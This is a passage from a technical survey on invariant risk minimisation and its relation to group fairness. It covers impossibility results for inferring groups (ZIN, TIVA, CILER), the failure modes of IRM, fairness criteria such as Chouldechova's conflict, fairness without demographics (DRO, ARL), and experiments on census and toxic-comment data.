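The two processes have different groups but identical mixtures, with the same proportions as the 10,000-image example. A method that uses only inputs and labels has access only to the mixture, so it must produce the same model in both cases, apart from chance differences between samples, and more data does not help.

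Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test. A model that follows shape is right 75% of the time under the original process and 10% under the mirrored one. A model that follows colour is right 10% and 85% of the time, respectively. By a hand calculation, even a rule designed with knowledge of both test sets cannot guarantee more than about 55% accuracy on both.

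Theorem 1 extends the example to data in general. Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of the label. They show that for any mixture of groups, there is another process that generates exactly the same inputs and labels, but in which at least one feature that was spurious in the original process directly causes the label.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. By the chain rule of probability,

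$$P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_v \mid y, x_s),$$

where $x_v$ is the invariant feature and $x_s$ the spurious one. A process can therefore draw $x_s$ first, then draw the label given $x_s$, and finally draw $x_v$ given both. The data look the same as before, but $x_s$ now causes the label. If there are several invariant features, it is enough to swap one of them.

The theorem does not make the two explanations equally plausible. Someone who knows how Coloured MNIST was made would reject the idea that a digit's colour causes its label. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, and an algorithm can use it only if someone builds it in.

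### The mirrored dataset

Lin and colleagues built the mirrored process as a real image dataset, called MCOLOR, and compared several methods on both versions:

| Method | Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM with the true groups | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

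EIIL learned to predict from shape on both datasets, which is right for Coloured MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. Its training accuracy was almost the same on each (72.5% and 74.0%), so nothing in training would have revealed the mistake. On MCOLOR it did 62 points worse than ERM, the method it is meant to improve on.

IRM did well on both datasets because it had the group labels. The feature whose reliability changes between groups is colour in Coloured MNIST and shape in MCOLOR, but this difference is not visible in the mixture.

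### Inferring groups from an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues' remedy, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $z$, extra information about each example such as its date or location. ZIN learns a function that turns $z$ into a probability $q_k(z)$ for each of $K$ groups, so two examples with the same $z$ get the same probabilities, whatever their labels.

Let $\omega$ be a classifier that all groups share, and let $\omega_k$ be a classifier for group $k$ alone. The loss in group $k$ is

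$$R_k(\omega,\Phi) = \frac1n\sum_i q_k(z_i)\,\ell\big(\omega(\Phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

and ZIN solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{q,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

The bracket measures how much a group would gain from having its own classifier. If the features have the same relation to the label everywhere, the gain is zero.

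The formula optimizes the partition and the model together, but the implementation approximates this in two stages. It first learns the partition during ordinary training, using a gradient penalty like the one in IRMv1, then fixes the partition and trains the model with that penalty.

The 10,000-image example shows what the auxiliary variable contributes. Suppose each image carries a year, and the two original groups come from different years. With half the squared error as the loss, the values are:

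| Features used | Average loss | Penalty, partition by year | Penalty, free partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Colour | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| Shape and colour | 0.218 | 0.0057 | 0.218 |

When the partition can depend only on the year, the model that uses shape alone has the lowest objective value once $\lambda$ exceeds about 27. When the partition can be chosen freely for each example, the penalty always equals the loss, because the search can put each label in its own group, where a constant classifier makes no errors. The objective is then $(1+\lambda)$ times the ordinary loss, so the ERM model minimizes it for every $\lambda$.

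### Two conditions on the auxiliary variable

Write $H(y \mid \cdot)$ for the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach with the given information. With cross-entropy loss and hard groups, this is the conditional entropy, a standard measure of remaining uncertainty. Lin and colleagues require two things of $z$:

- **Invariance preserving.** For the invariant features $x_v$ and every allowed partition $q$, $H(y \mid x_v, q(z)) = H(y \mid x_v)$. No partition that depends on $z$ may make the invariant features look unstable.
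- **Non-invariance distinguishing.** For each spurious feature $s$ there is some allowed partition $q$ with $H(y \mid s) - H(y \mid s, q(z)) \ge C$, where $C > 0$. Some partition must expose each spurious feature.

Theorem 2 shows that ZIN then selects exactly the invariant features, given three further assumptions. The model must be flexible enough to fit the label almost as well as its features allow. Every feature must add some information about the label that the others lack. When other features are added to a spurious one, the combined penalty must stay at least a fraction $\delta$ of the penalty for the spurious feature alone, so that its instability can still be detected.

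The penalty weight $\lambda$ must also be large enough. With a perfectly flexible model, the theorem requires $\lambda > H(y)/(\delta C)$, where $H(y)$ is the loss with no features. This loss is the most that a spurious feature could remove, and $\delta C$ is the least penalty for using one. When the best partition barely exposes a spurious feature, $C$ is tiny, so the guarantee is hard to use. In the example with years, $C$ is 0.005 and the theorem requires $\lambda$ above 100, although 27 is enough.

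Both conditions are necessary for this objective to work. If some allowed partition makes the invariant features look unstable, they incur a penalty, and with a large $\lambda$ the model does better by dropping at least some of them. If no allowed partition makes a spurious feature look unstable, that feature incurs no penalty and still lowers the loss, so the model keeps it. A method with a different objective could need different conditions, but Theorem 1 still applies if the method uses only inputs and labels.

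Partitions computed from the label violate the invariance-preserving condition most severely, because once the group reveals the label, $H(y \mid x_v, q) = 0$ whatever the invariant features are. The same problem affects partitions computed from the input and label together, and partitions that give each example its own free probability, since a search over such partitions can reproduce the label split. EIIL gives each example its own free probability, so its success depends on stopping after one search with a suitable reference model.

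Partitions computed from the input alone can also fail. If the 10,000 images are split by colour, 94% of the red digits from 5 to 9 have label 1, compared with 35% of the green ones, so shape looks unstable even though it is the invariant feature.

Lin and colleagues checked the conditions on simulated data in which each example has a position in a square. The invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in one half of the square and 80% in the other, and only the second coordinate determines the half. They then gave ZIN different inputs for its partition and tested it on four groups, in which the spurious agreement ranged from 99.9% down to 10%:

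| Input to the partition | Condition it breaks | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | None | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | Non-invariance distinguishing | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Features | Invariance preserving | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| Features and label | Invariance preserving | 71.1% | 58.9% |

Using the first coordinate alone gave essentially the same result as ERM (56.2% and 16.6%), as the theory predicts for an uninformative variable. Adding it to the useful second coordinate did not hurt performance. The partition based on features and label scored almost the same as EIIL on these data (71.0% and 58.7%). This is consistent with the two-stage implementation, which makes ZIN with this input nearly the same procedure as EIIL.

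### Which variables qualify

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, helps in choosing $z$. The invariance-preserving condition holds if $z$ carries no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. This is the case when the invariant features block every path in the graph between $z$ and the label, or when no path connects them. The time or place a photograph was taken can serve as $z$ if it affects the picture but is related to the label only through the invariant features.

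A direct cause or effect of the label does not qualify, because it carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. Climate, for example, is a doubtful choice for recognising types of land cover in satellite data, because it helps to predict what grows in a place.

Partitioning X-rays by hospital can fail for the same reason. If pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, the groups have unequal label proportions. This makes a useful sign of the disease look unstable, as with EIIL's groups on the sentence pairs.

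A coin flip for each image, used as an auxiliary variable, would satisfy the invariance-preserving condition but expose no spurious feature. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend using as many auxiliary variables as possible, provided that each meets the condition. The flexibility of the partition function also needs limits. An exact timestamp is nearly unique to each example, so a very flexible function of it could sort the training examples by label. Lin and colleagues used a small network with 32 hidden units.

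The main practical difficulty is that the invariance-preserving condition refers to the invariant features, which the method is meant to find. Nobody can verify the condition from the data alone, so the choice of $z$ depends on knowledge of how the data arose.

### Looking for the variable inside the input

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, tried to remove that dependence. Their method, TIVA, looks for a suitable variable among the input features. It uses ZIN's objective, but the partition depends on features $u(x)$ that must be statistically independent of the label:

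$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{q,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ \mathcal{L}(\omega,\Phi,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K,q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(u(x);\,y) = 0.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is ZIN's objective with a partition computed from $u(x)$, and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Unlike ZIN's condition, independence from the label does not involve the unknown invariant features, so one can estimate it from the data.

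A lemma shows that, under an added assumption called faithfulness, a feature independent of the label meets the invariance-preserving condition. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only when the causal graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel. The feature therefore cannot be a direct or indirect effect of the label. Any variable that is not such an effect gives no further information about the label once the label's direct causes are known.

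TIVA also needs the input to contain features that are independent of the label, and these must expose every spurious feature. For example, camera type might be independent of the label but affect the colour of the image, which the label also affects. Splitting the data by camera type then reveals that colour is unreliable.

Tan and colleagues say that their method, TIVA, does not violate ZIN's impossibility result. This is correct for a method that selects individual features, because it makes two extra assumptions, faithfulness and the existence of a suitable feature. In the two-bit example, shape and colour are both related to the label, so TIVA has no suitable feature to select.

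The argument is weaker when a network builds $u(x)$ by combining features. In the 10,000 images, whether colour and shape match is independent of the label, so splitting the images by whether they match satisfies TIVA's constraint. But shape predicts the label correctly in 94% of the matching images and 35% of the others, so this partition makes the invariant feature look very unstable. A model that uses both features incurs no penalty, because together they determine which group each image is in. Minimising the objective then gives the ERM model, which follows colour whenever the two features conflict.

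TIVA has two versions. For tabular data, it learns which columns help predict the label and builds the partition from the rest. For images, it trains a network to extract features from which a second network cannot predict the label, while a third network reconstructs the input from these features and a separate set of features. Only the image version is exposed to the problem with combinations.

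The published results are mixed. On a CelebA task with smiling as the label and sex as the spurious feature, worst-case accuracy was 60.3% for the image version, 45.7% for the tabular version, 47.6% for ERM, and 75.0% for IRM with the true groups. On land-cover data, both versions scored about 68% in a region absent from training, against 58.3% for ERM, but the input included latitude and longitude, so the data already contained a good auxiliary variable. On simulated data with a time shift, the tabular version's worst-case accuracy ranged from 34.8% to 82.8% across settings. It was lowest when the spurious feature varied little over time and the invariant feature was weak, a setting where EIIL reached 59.4%.

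### Restricting the hidden groups

Another way to add information is to assume a mathematical form for the hidden groups. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) do this for recommender systems in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*. They represent a user's circumstances by a hidden variable and divide the user's preferences into a stable part and a part that responds to the circumstances.

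They first prove their own impossibility result, that without restrictions no amount of data can determine a unique model. This is because one can relabel the values of the hidden variable, or mix the stable preferences with the responsive ones, and adjust the rest of the model so that it predicts exactly the same clicks.

Their model, CILER, removes this ambiguity with two restrictions. The hidden variable must follow an exponential-family distribution, such as a normal or gamma distribution, whose parameters depend on what is known about the user. It must also affect preferences through a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the same information. If the user information varies enough, the model is correctly specified, and the mapping from preferences to item scores is sufficiently regular, the data determine the responsive preferences up to the order of their components and a reversible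 transformation of each one.

The known user information plays a role similar to ZIN's auxiliary variable. CILER has a different aim, though, since it keeps the responsive preferences and averages its predictions over the possible circumstances. It ranked first on all twelve measures of performance under shift, across three datasets. These results do not show that it recovered the true division, because a misspecified model can also predict well.

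The methods differ as follows in what they assume:

| Method | Assumption that decides which features are invariant | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | ERM relies on the spurious features | No |
| HRM | Spurious features differ more between clusters than invariant ones do | No |
| ZIN | The auxiliary variable adds nothing about the label beyond the invariant features, and exposes every spurious feature | No, it takes causal knowledge |
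| TIVA | Faithfulness holds, and some input features are independent of the label and expose every spurious feature | Only the independence |
| CILER | The hidden variable and its effects have the assumed form, and user information varies enough | Only indirectly |

### What true groups identify

Theorem 1 does not apply when the true groups are known, but a method may still fail to find the invariant features. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, studied the strongest form of invariance, which requires the entire distribution of the label given a set of variables to be the same in every group. With enough variation between groups, a set meets this requirement exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of the label's direct or indirect effects.

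Many sets can therefore pass, because adding an irrelevant variable to the direct causes changes nothing. This does not hurt prediction, but it means that invariance identifies the causes only as the smallest set that passes. Even that requires the groups to differ in ways that make every set fail if it contains an effect of the label or omits a cause. The groups may differ enough to rule out one of these kinds of set but not the other.

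Testing for invariance is also difficult with limited data. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs for the test wrongly rejected invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. The design Patel chose reduced these false rejections but did not eliminate the problem.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions for regression with several known groups. Leaving out an invariant predictor or adding a spurious one must break invariance. A further condition rules out cases where spurious predictors exactly compensate for a missing invariant one.

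### How many groups IRM needs

Spurious features can also cancel each other's instability. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed a model in which every feature is the label times some strength, plus normally distributed noise. The strength is the same in every group for invariant features and varies between groups for spurious ones.

IRM can select spurious features even when the strength of each one differs between groups. Suppose two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1, have strengths 2 and 1 in the first group and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum has strength 3 in both groups, so it satisfies the invariance rule. If the invariant feature has strength 1 and the same noise, a classifier that uses it is wrong 16% of the time, while one that uses the sum is wrong only 2% of the time. IRM therefore selects the sum. If both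 spurious strengths change sign at test, that classifier is wrong 98% of the time.

The trick would fail if there were a third group with strengths 2 and 2, because no weighted sum of the two features has the same nonzero strength in all three groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear models with unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more groups than spurious feature dimensions. Otherwise its solution relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

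This seriously limits inferred partitions. EIIL produces two groups, which in this linear setting is enough for only one spurious dimension. ZIN has the same problem. When the features are an unknown linear mixture and not directly visible, Lin and colleagues' guarantee requires more than $d - r + d/r$ groups, where $d$ is the dimension of the input and $r$ is the rank of the learned feature map.

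For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost minimises the IRMv1 objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training groups. But on test groups far from the training data, it makes the same prediction as ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

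### When the penalty misses the rule

IRM can fail with enough groups too, because the IRMv1 penalty is weaker than the invariance rule. Kamath and colleagues gave a two-bit example in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training groups, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. At test, colour agrees only 10% of the time. Half the squared error is:

| Predictor | Training group 1 | Training group 2 | Test group |
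|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant predictor (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the exact gradient constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The constraint requires only that no rescaling of the outputs lowers the loss in any group. The bottom predictor meets it by being very confident (0.96) when shape and colour match, and cautious (0.29, following shape) when they conflict. They usually conflict in the test group, so the predictor is too cautious there. It still passes the gradient check in every group, including the test group, even though the expected label for a given output differs between groups.

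Colour is the weaker feature here, yet IRM depends on it more than ERM does. Adding groups does not solve this as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in every group. With neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally badly, so the failure was milder in practice than in the exact calculation.

Kamath and colleagues also asked when invariance across the training groups carries over to new ones. They showed that two training groups are enough in nearly all cases if the full invariance rule is used, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the probabilities are an analytic (particularly smooth) function of the group. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation between feature and label can start to change just outside the range of the training groups. For the weaker gradient constraint, their proof requires infinitely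 many training groups.

The exact constraint is also fragile with finite data. In an example with three groups, after the agreement rates changed by at most half a percentage point, as they might from sampling noise, the only model that satisfied the constraint was one that outputs zero for every input. IRMv1 can tolerate such noise with a moderate $\lambda$, which is another reason its results depend on $\lambda$.

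### Samples, diversity and computing time

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the useful variation between groups by $\gamma$, the largest difference between groups in the average spurious features. Their main model is linear with normally distributed noise, and the groups differ in how strongly the label affects each spurious feature. If these strengths are the same in every group, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Their general sufficient condition requires more groups than spurious dimensions, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

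When the groups vary in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per group is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $k$ the number of invariant ones and $m$ the number of groups. Halving the difference between groups therefore quadruples the data required, so a few very different groups can be worth more than many similar ones. In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

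Computing time may be a further obstacle. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems with a single invariant direction that an exhaustive search can find from a reasonable number of examples. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is hard. This holds even with two groups and large differences between them. The result depends on that assumption and concerns worst cases, so it does not show that ordinary image datasets are hard in this way. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

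The evidence from photographs is weaker. Worst-group accuracy for IRM on Waterbirds rose from 74% in a "low diversity" setting to 86% in a "high diversity" one, but the second setting also removed the shared link between bird and background. ERM improved even more, from 68% to 84%, so an easier dataset probably explains much of IRM's gain.

Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between groups. If it varies little, collecting more diverse groups should help more than collecting more examples from similar ones. This check is informative for groups that come with the data, but much less so for a free adversarial partition, because the search can produce a large difference in correlation between groups for any feature, including the invariant one.

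## The link to group fairness

The groups discussed so far have mostly been sets of images that share a background, colour or year. In research on algorithmic fairness, the groups are people who share a sex, race or age band, and researchers ask whether a model treats those groups alike. The invariance rule is one of several standard definitions of equal treatment. It generally conflicts with the others when the label is more common in one group than in another.

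### Three fairness criteria

Let $g$ be a person's demographic group, $y$ the true label (0 or 1), $S(x)$ the model's score and $\hat y$ the yes-or-no prediction that comes from comparing the score with a threshold. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in both groups:

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid g=1) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid g=2).$$

A lender that satisfies it approves the same percentage of men and women. Equalised odds requires the same error rates, so for each true label $y$

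$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid y,\, g=1) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid y,\, g=2).$$

Here a woman who would repay has the same chance of approval as a man who would repay, and likewise for people who would default. Group sufficiency requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. For every score $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid S(x)=s,\ g=1\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid S(x)=s,\ g=2\,].$$

If men with a score of 0.7 repay 70% of the time, women with that score do too. Many papers call this calibration within groups, although strict calibration also requires the shared repayment rate to equal the score.

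Group sufficiency is the invariance rule applied to a single score instead of learned features, and to demographic groups instead of image backgrounds. Creager and colleagues draw on this link to use the IRMv1 penalty for fairness, because the penalty pushes a model that outputs one number towards group sufficiency, though it only approximates the rule.

Simple models may not need the penalty. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt concluded in 2019 that ERM with a convex loss tends to satisfy group sufficiency without any fairness constraint. Intuitively, if the features reveal the group and the model predicts the label from them as well as possible, also knowing the group would not improve the prediction. Their theory does not cover neural networks.

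Other domain generalisation methods have fairness counterparts too. This table adapts the comparison that Creager and colleagues drew up:

| What the method controls | Needs group labels? | Domain generalisation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distribution of predictions or features | Yes | Domain-adversarial training | Demographic parity |
| Equal predictions for examples with the same true label | Yes | Adversarial training within each class | Equalised odds |
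| Equal expected label, given the features or score | Yes | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| The same, for the worst partition | No | EIIL | EIIL |
| Equal average loss | Yes | V-REx | Methods that equalise loss across demographic groups |
| Lowest possible loss in the worst group | Yes | GroupDRO | Max-min fairness |
| Lowest possible loss under the worst reweighting | No | Distributionally robust optimisation | Repeated loss minimisation, ARL |
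| Predictions that match the labels at each score, in many groups at once | No | – | Multicalibration |

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied instruments that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who do reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the instrument fails to flag. The false-positive rate is then

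$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

Suppose that two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and that the instrument has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both. The formula gives false-positive rates of 20% and 5%, so people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. No adjustment to the instrument can remove this gap while precision and miss rates stay equal across the two groups.

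Equal precision is weaker than group sufficiency, which also requires the reoffending rate among unflagged people to be equal. The last column below shows what the first group would need for that, assuming 1,000 people in each group and a score with only two values:

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50%, same precision and miss rate | Base rate 50%, group sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 500 | 600 |
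| Reoffending rate among the flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffending rate among the unflagged | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 24% |

Under group sufficiency, both error rates differ between the groups, and the instrument flags 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve 2.3 months more on average than their counterparts in the second.

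The same pattern appeared in COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The developer replied that precision was equal across races. Chouldechova showed that both findings follow from the data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even with equal precision and equal miss rates, the formula gives a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

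*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict does not arise when base rates are equal or when the instrument has no false positives. It also observes that precision tends to matter more to the person making the decision, and error rates to the people affected by it.

When the groups are demographic, an invariance penalty promotes group sufficiency. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the penalty works against equalised odds and demographic parity. Using a discriminator to remove group information from the features promotes demographic parity but can damage sufficiency. Creager and colleagues describe Chouldechova's theorem as a conflict between calibration and demographic parity, but the proof concerns error rates.

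### Fairness without demographic labels

Developers often cannot collect the labels these criteria refer to. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020) gives the example of American creditors, who must lend fairly but generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that ignoring the problem can make it worse over time. Consider a speech recogniser that its developer retrains on data from its current users. ERM gives a small group little weight, so its members get worse results and some leave. The next training set contains fewer of them, and their results worsen again. If $n_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ their average loss, $\nu$ the fraction who stay at a given loss and $b_k$ the number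 of newcomers, each round gives

$$n_k^{(t+1)} = n_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k.$$

Even a fair starting point can be unstable. In a simulation with two groups of equal size and equal accuracy, chance differences made one group slightly smaller. ERM then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared from the data.

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit:

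$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\ D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)], \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2.$$

$P$ is the distribution of the data, $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the reweighted distribution $Q$ is from $P$, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest group share to protect. The optimum is an upper bound on the loss of every group at least that large, whoever its members are. In practice, training gives no weight to examples whose loss is below a threshold and extra weight to those far above it.

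In the simulation, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American and Standard American English and had 1,000 crowdworkers rate them. On the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. The researchers used those answers to simulate the long-run effects on user numbers.

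The model with the best guarantee can be useless for prediction. One subset of the 10,000-image example has 375 images of each of four kinds: colour and shape both right, both wrong, only colour right, and only shape right. Neither feature predicts the label in this subset, which is 15% of the data. A model that outputs zero for every image has a loss of 0.5 on any subset, and any other model has a higher loss on this one. So if $\alpha_{\min}$ is 15%, the model that outputs zero for every image has the best guarantee.

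Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method of Lahoti and colleagues, limits the adversary to avoid such pessimism. A second network $f_\phi$ looks at each example's features and label and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The two networks play the game

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

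Every example keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary can raise the weights only in regions it can represent, so scattered outliers have less influence than under DRO. A simple linear adversary worked best.

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on income, law-school and COMPAS data. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC of any protected group:

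| Dataset | ERM | DRO | ARL | Reweighting by true group size | Closing the gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.876 | 0.835 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.679 | 0.645 |

ARL beat DRO every time, but compared with ERM on this measure, it gained only about one point on two datasets and lost 1.6 points on the third. The gain for the smallest group in the income data was larger, from 0.875 to 0.942. The results in the final column, from a method that uses the true groups, show that narrowing a gap does not necessarily help the group that does worst.

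ARL assumes that the other data contain information about protected groups. A linear model predicted race with 90% accuracy on the income data and 94% on the law-school data, but 61% on COMPAS. These accuracies can mislead, because always guessing the most common race also gives high accuracy when that race is much more common than the others. Wrong labels also hurt both ARL and DRO. DRO's performance fell sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and 20% was the group size set for Hashimoto's method.

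ARL and EIIL both search for the worst case without demographic labels. ARL changes how much each example counts and lets the model use any feature that lowers the weighted loss, while EIIL followed by IRM adds the invariance penalty. Reweighting suits a test population that mixes the same kinds of people in new proportions, whereas invariance is meant for cases where a feature's relationship to the label changes. On Coloured MNIST, Creager and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 20.7% for ARL and 68.4% for EIIL.

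Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends calibration to every group that an efficient algorithm can pick out from the inputs. Within each group, the predictions must match the observed label rates at every score level. Checking all of these groups by brute force is slow, so Kim, Ghorbani and Zou proposed multiaccuracy, which checks only average accuracy in each group. An auditing model repeatedly searches for a group with errors and corrects the predictions there.

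Because these groups depend only on inputs, the search cannot sort people by label as EIIL's can. For the same reason, multicalibration does not remove spurious features. In the 10,000 images, the best predictor from both colour and shape is calibrated on every group of inputs, yet it follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict.

### Two fairness tests of EIIL

Creager and colleagues built Adult-Confounded from 48,842 American census records from 1994, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled four subgroups, defined by sex and by whether the person is black. In the training set, 94% of men and 6% of women in both racial categories have high incomes. The test set reverses these rates. Predicting high income for men and low income for women is therefore correct 94% of the time in training and 6% at test, and race adds no predictive information.

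Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for ARL and 78.8% for EIIL followed by IRM. In an ablation that separated the effect of reweighting from that of the penalty, EIIL reached 79.8%, compared with 69.2% without the invariance penalty and 17.6% with random groups instead of inferred ones. A given EIIL score also corresponded to more similar outcome rates across the four subgroups than a given ARL score did, though the match was noisy.

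The reversal is far more extreme than ordinary population changes, and Creager and colleagues chose each method's settings using 20 evaluations on the test distribution. The result shows that EIIL can find a strong hidden link between sex and income, but it provides little evidence about fairness on the original census data.

The other test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, 269,038 of them in the training set. Some comments mention an identity such as a religion or race. The groups for worst-group accuracy combine identity and toxicity:

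| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| EIIL, followed by GroupDRO | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| GroupDRO with identity labels (oracle) | 89.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL closed about two thirds of the gap to the oracle. However, because the reference model was constant, EIIL's two groups were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. The gain came from balancing these two classes, and the partition contained no information about identity.

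### Toxic comments and the choice of groups

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used the same source of comments to test IRM with groups built by hand. Roughly 28% of the comments about black people are labeled toxic, compared with 11% overall, so a classifier may treat a mention of black people as a sign of toxicity. They sampled two training groups, in which 80% and 90% of the comments about a chosen demographic are toxic, and a test group in which 10% are. Half of all comments in each group are toxic, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

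| Demographic mentioned | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, IRM | Equalised-odds gap, ERM | Equalised-odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the error rates for comments that mention the demographic and those that do not. IRM narrowed it substantially for three of the four demographics. This is consistent with the conflict described above, because here the mention of the demographic is the spurious feature and the groups are separate samples of comments. A model that stops using the mention can move closer to equalised odds.

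Demographic parity is a poor measure of fairness in this experiment. In the test group, 10% of the comments that mention the demographic are toxic, against 90% of the rest. A model with false positive and false negative rates of 20% on both sets of comments would therefore flag 26% of those that mention the demographic and 74% of the rest, a gap of 48 points. IRM's gaps were between 2 and 5.4 points, partly because it still flagged comments that mention the demographic too readily.

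IRM also fell well short of the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a fully invariant model, even though they tuned it partly on test data. To find out what it had learned, they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors or by their average, which removes information about length. IRM scored 62.3% at test with the sum and exactly 50% with the average. The invariant feature was probably comment length, which does not make a comment toxic and would be of little use on a platform that limits length.

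The choice of groups can determine who benefits. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to select the words in a tweet that a classifier may see. A second classifier also sees the tweet's group, and the penalty grows with how much the group improves its predictions, much as in ZIN. One version groups tweets by whether they contain words from a list of identity terms and offensive words, and the other groups them by the writer's dialect, as predicted by a model.

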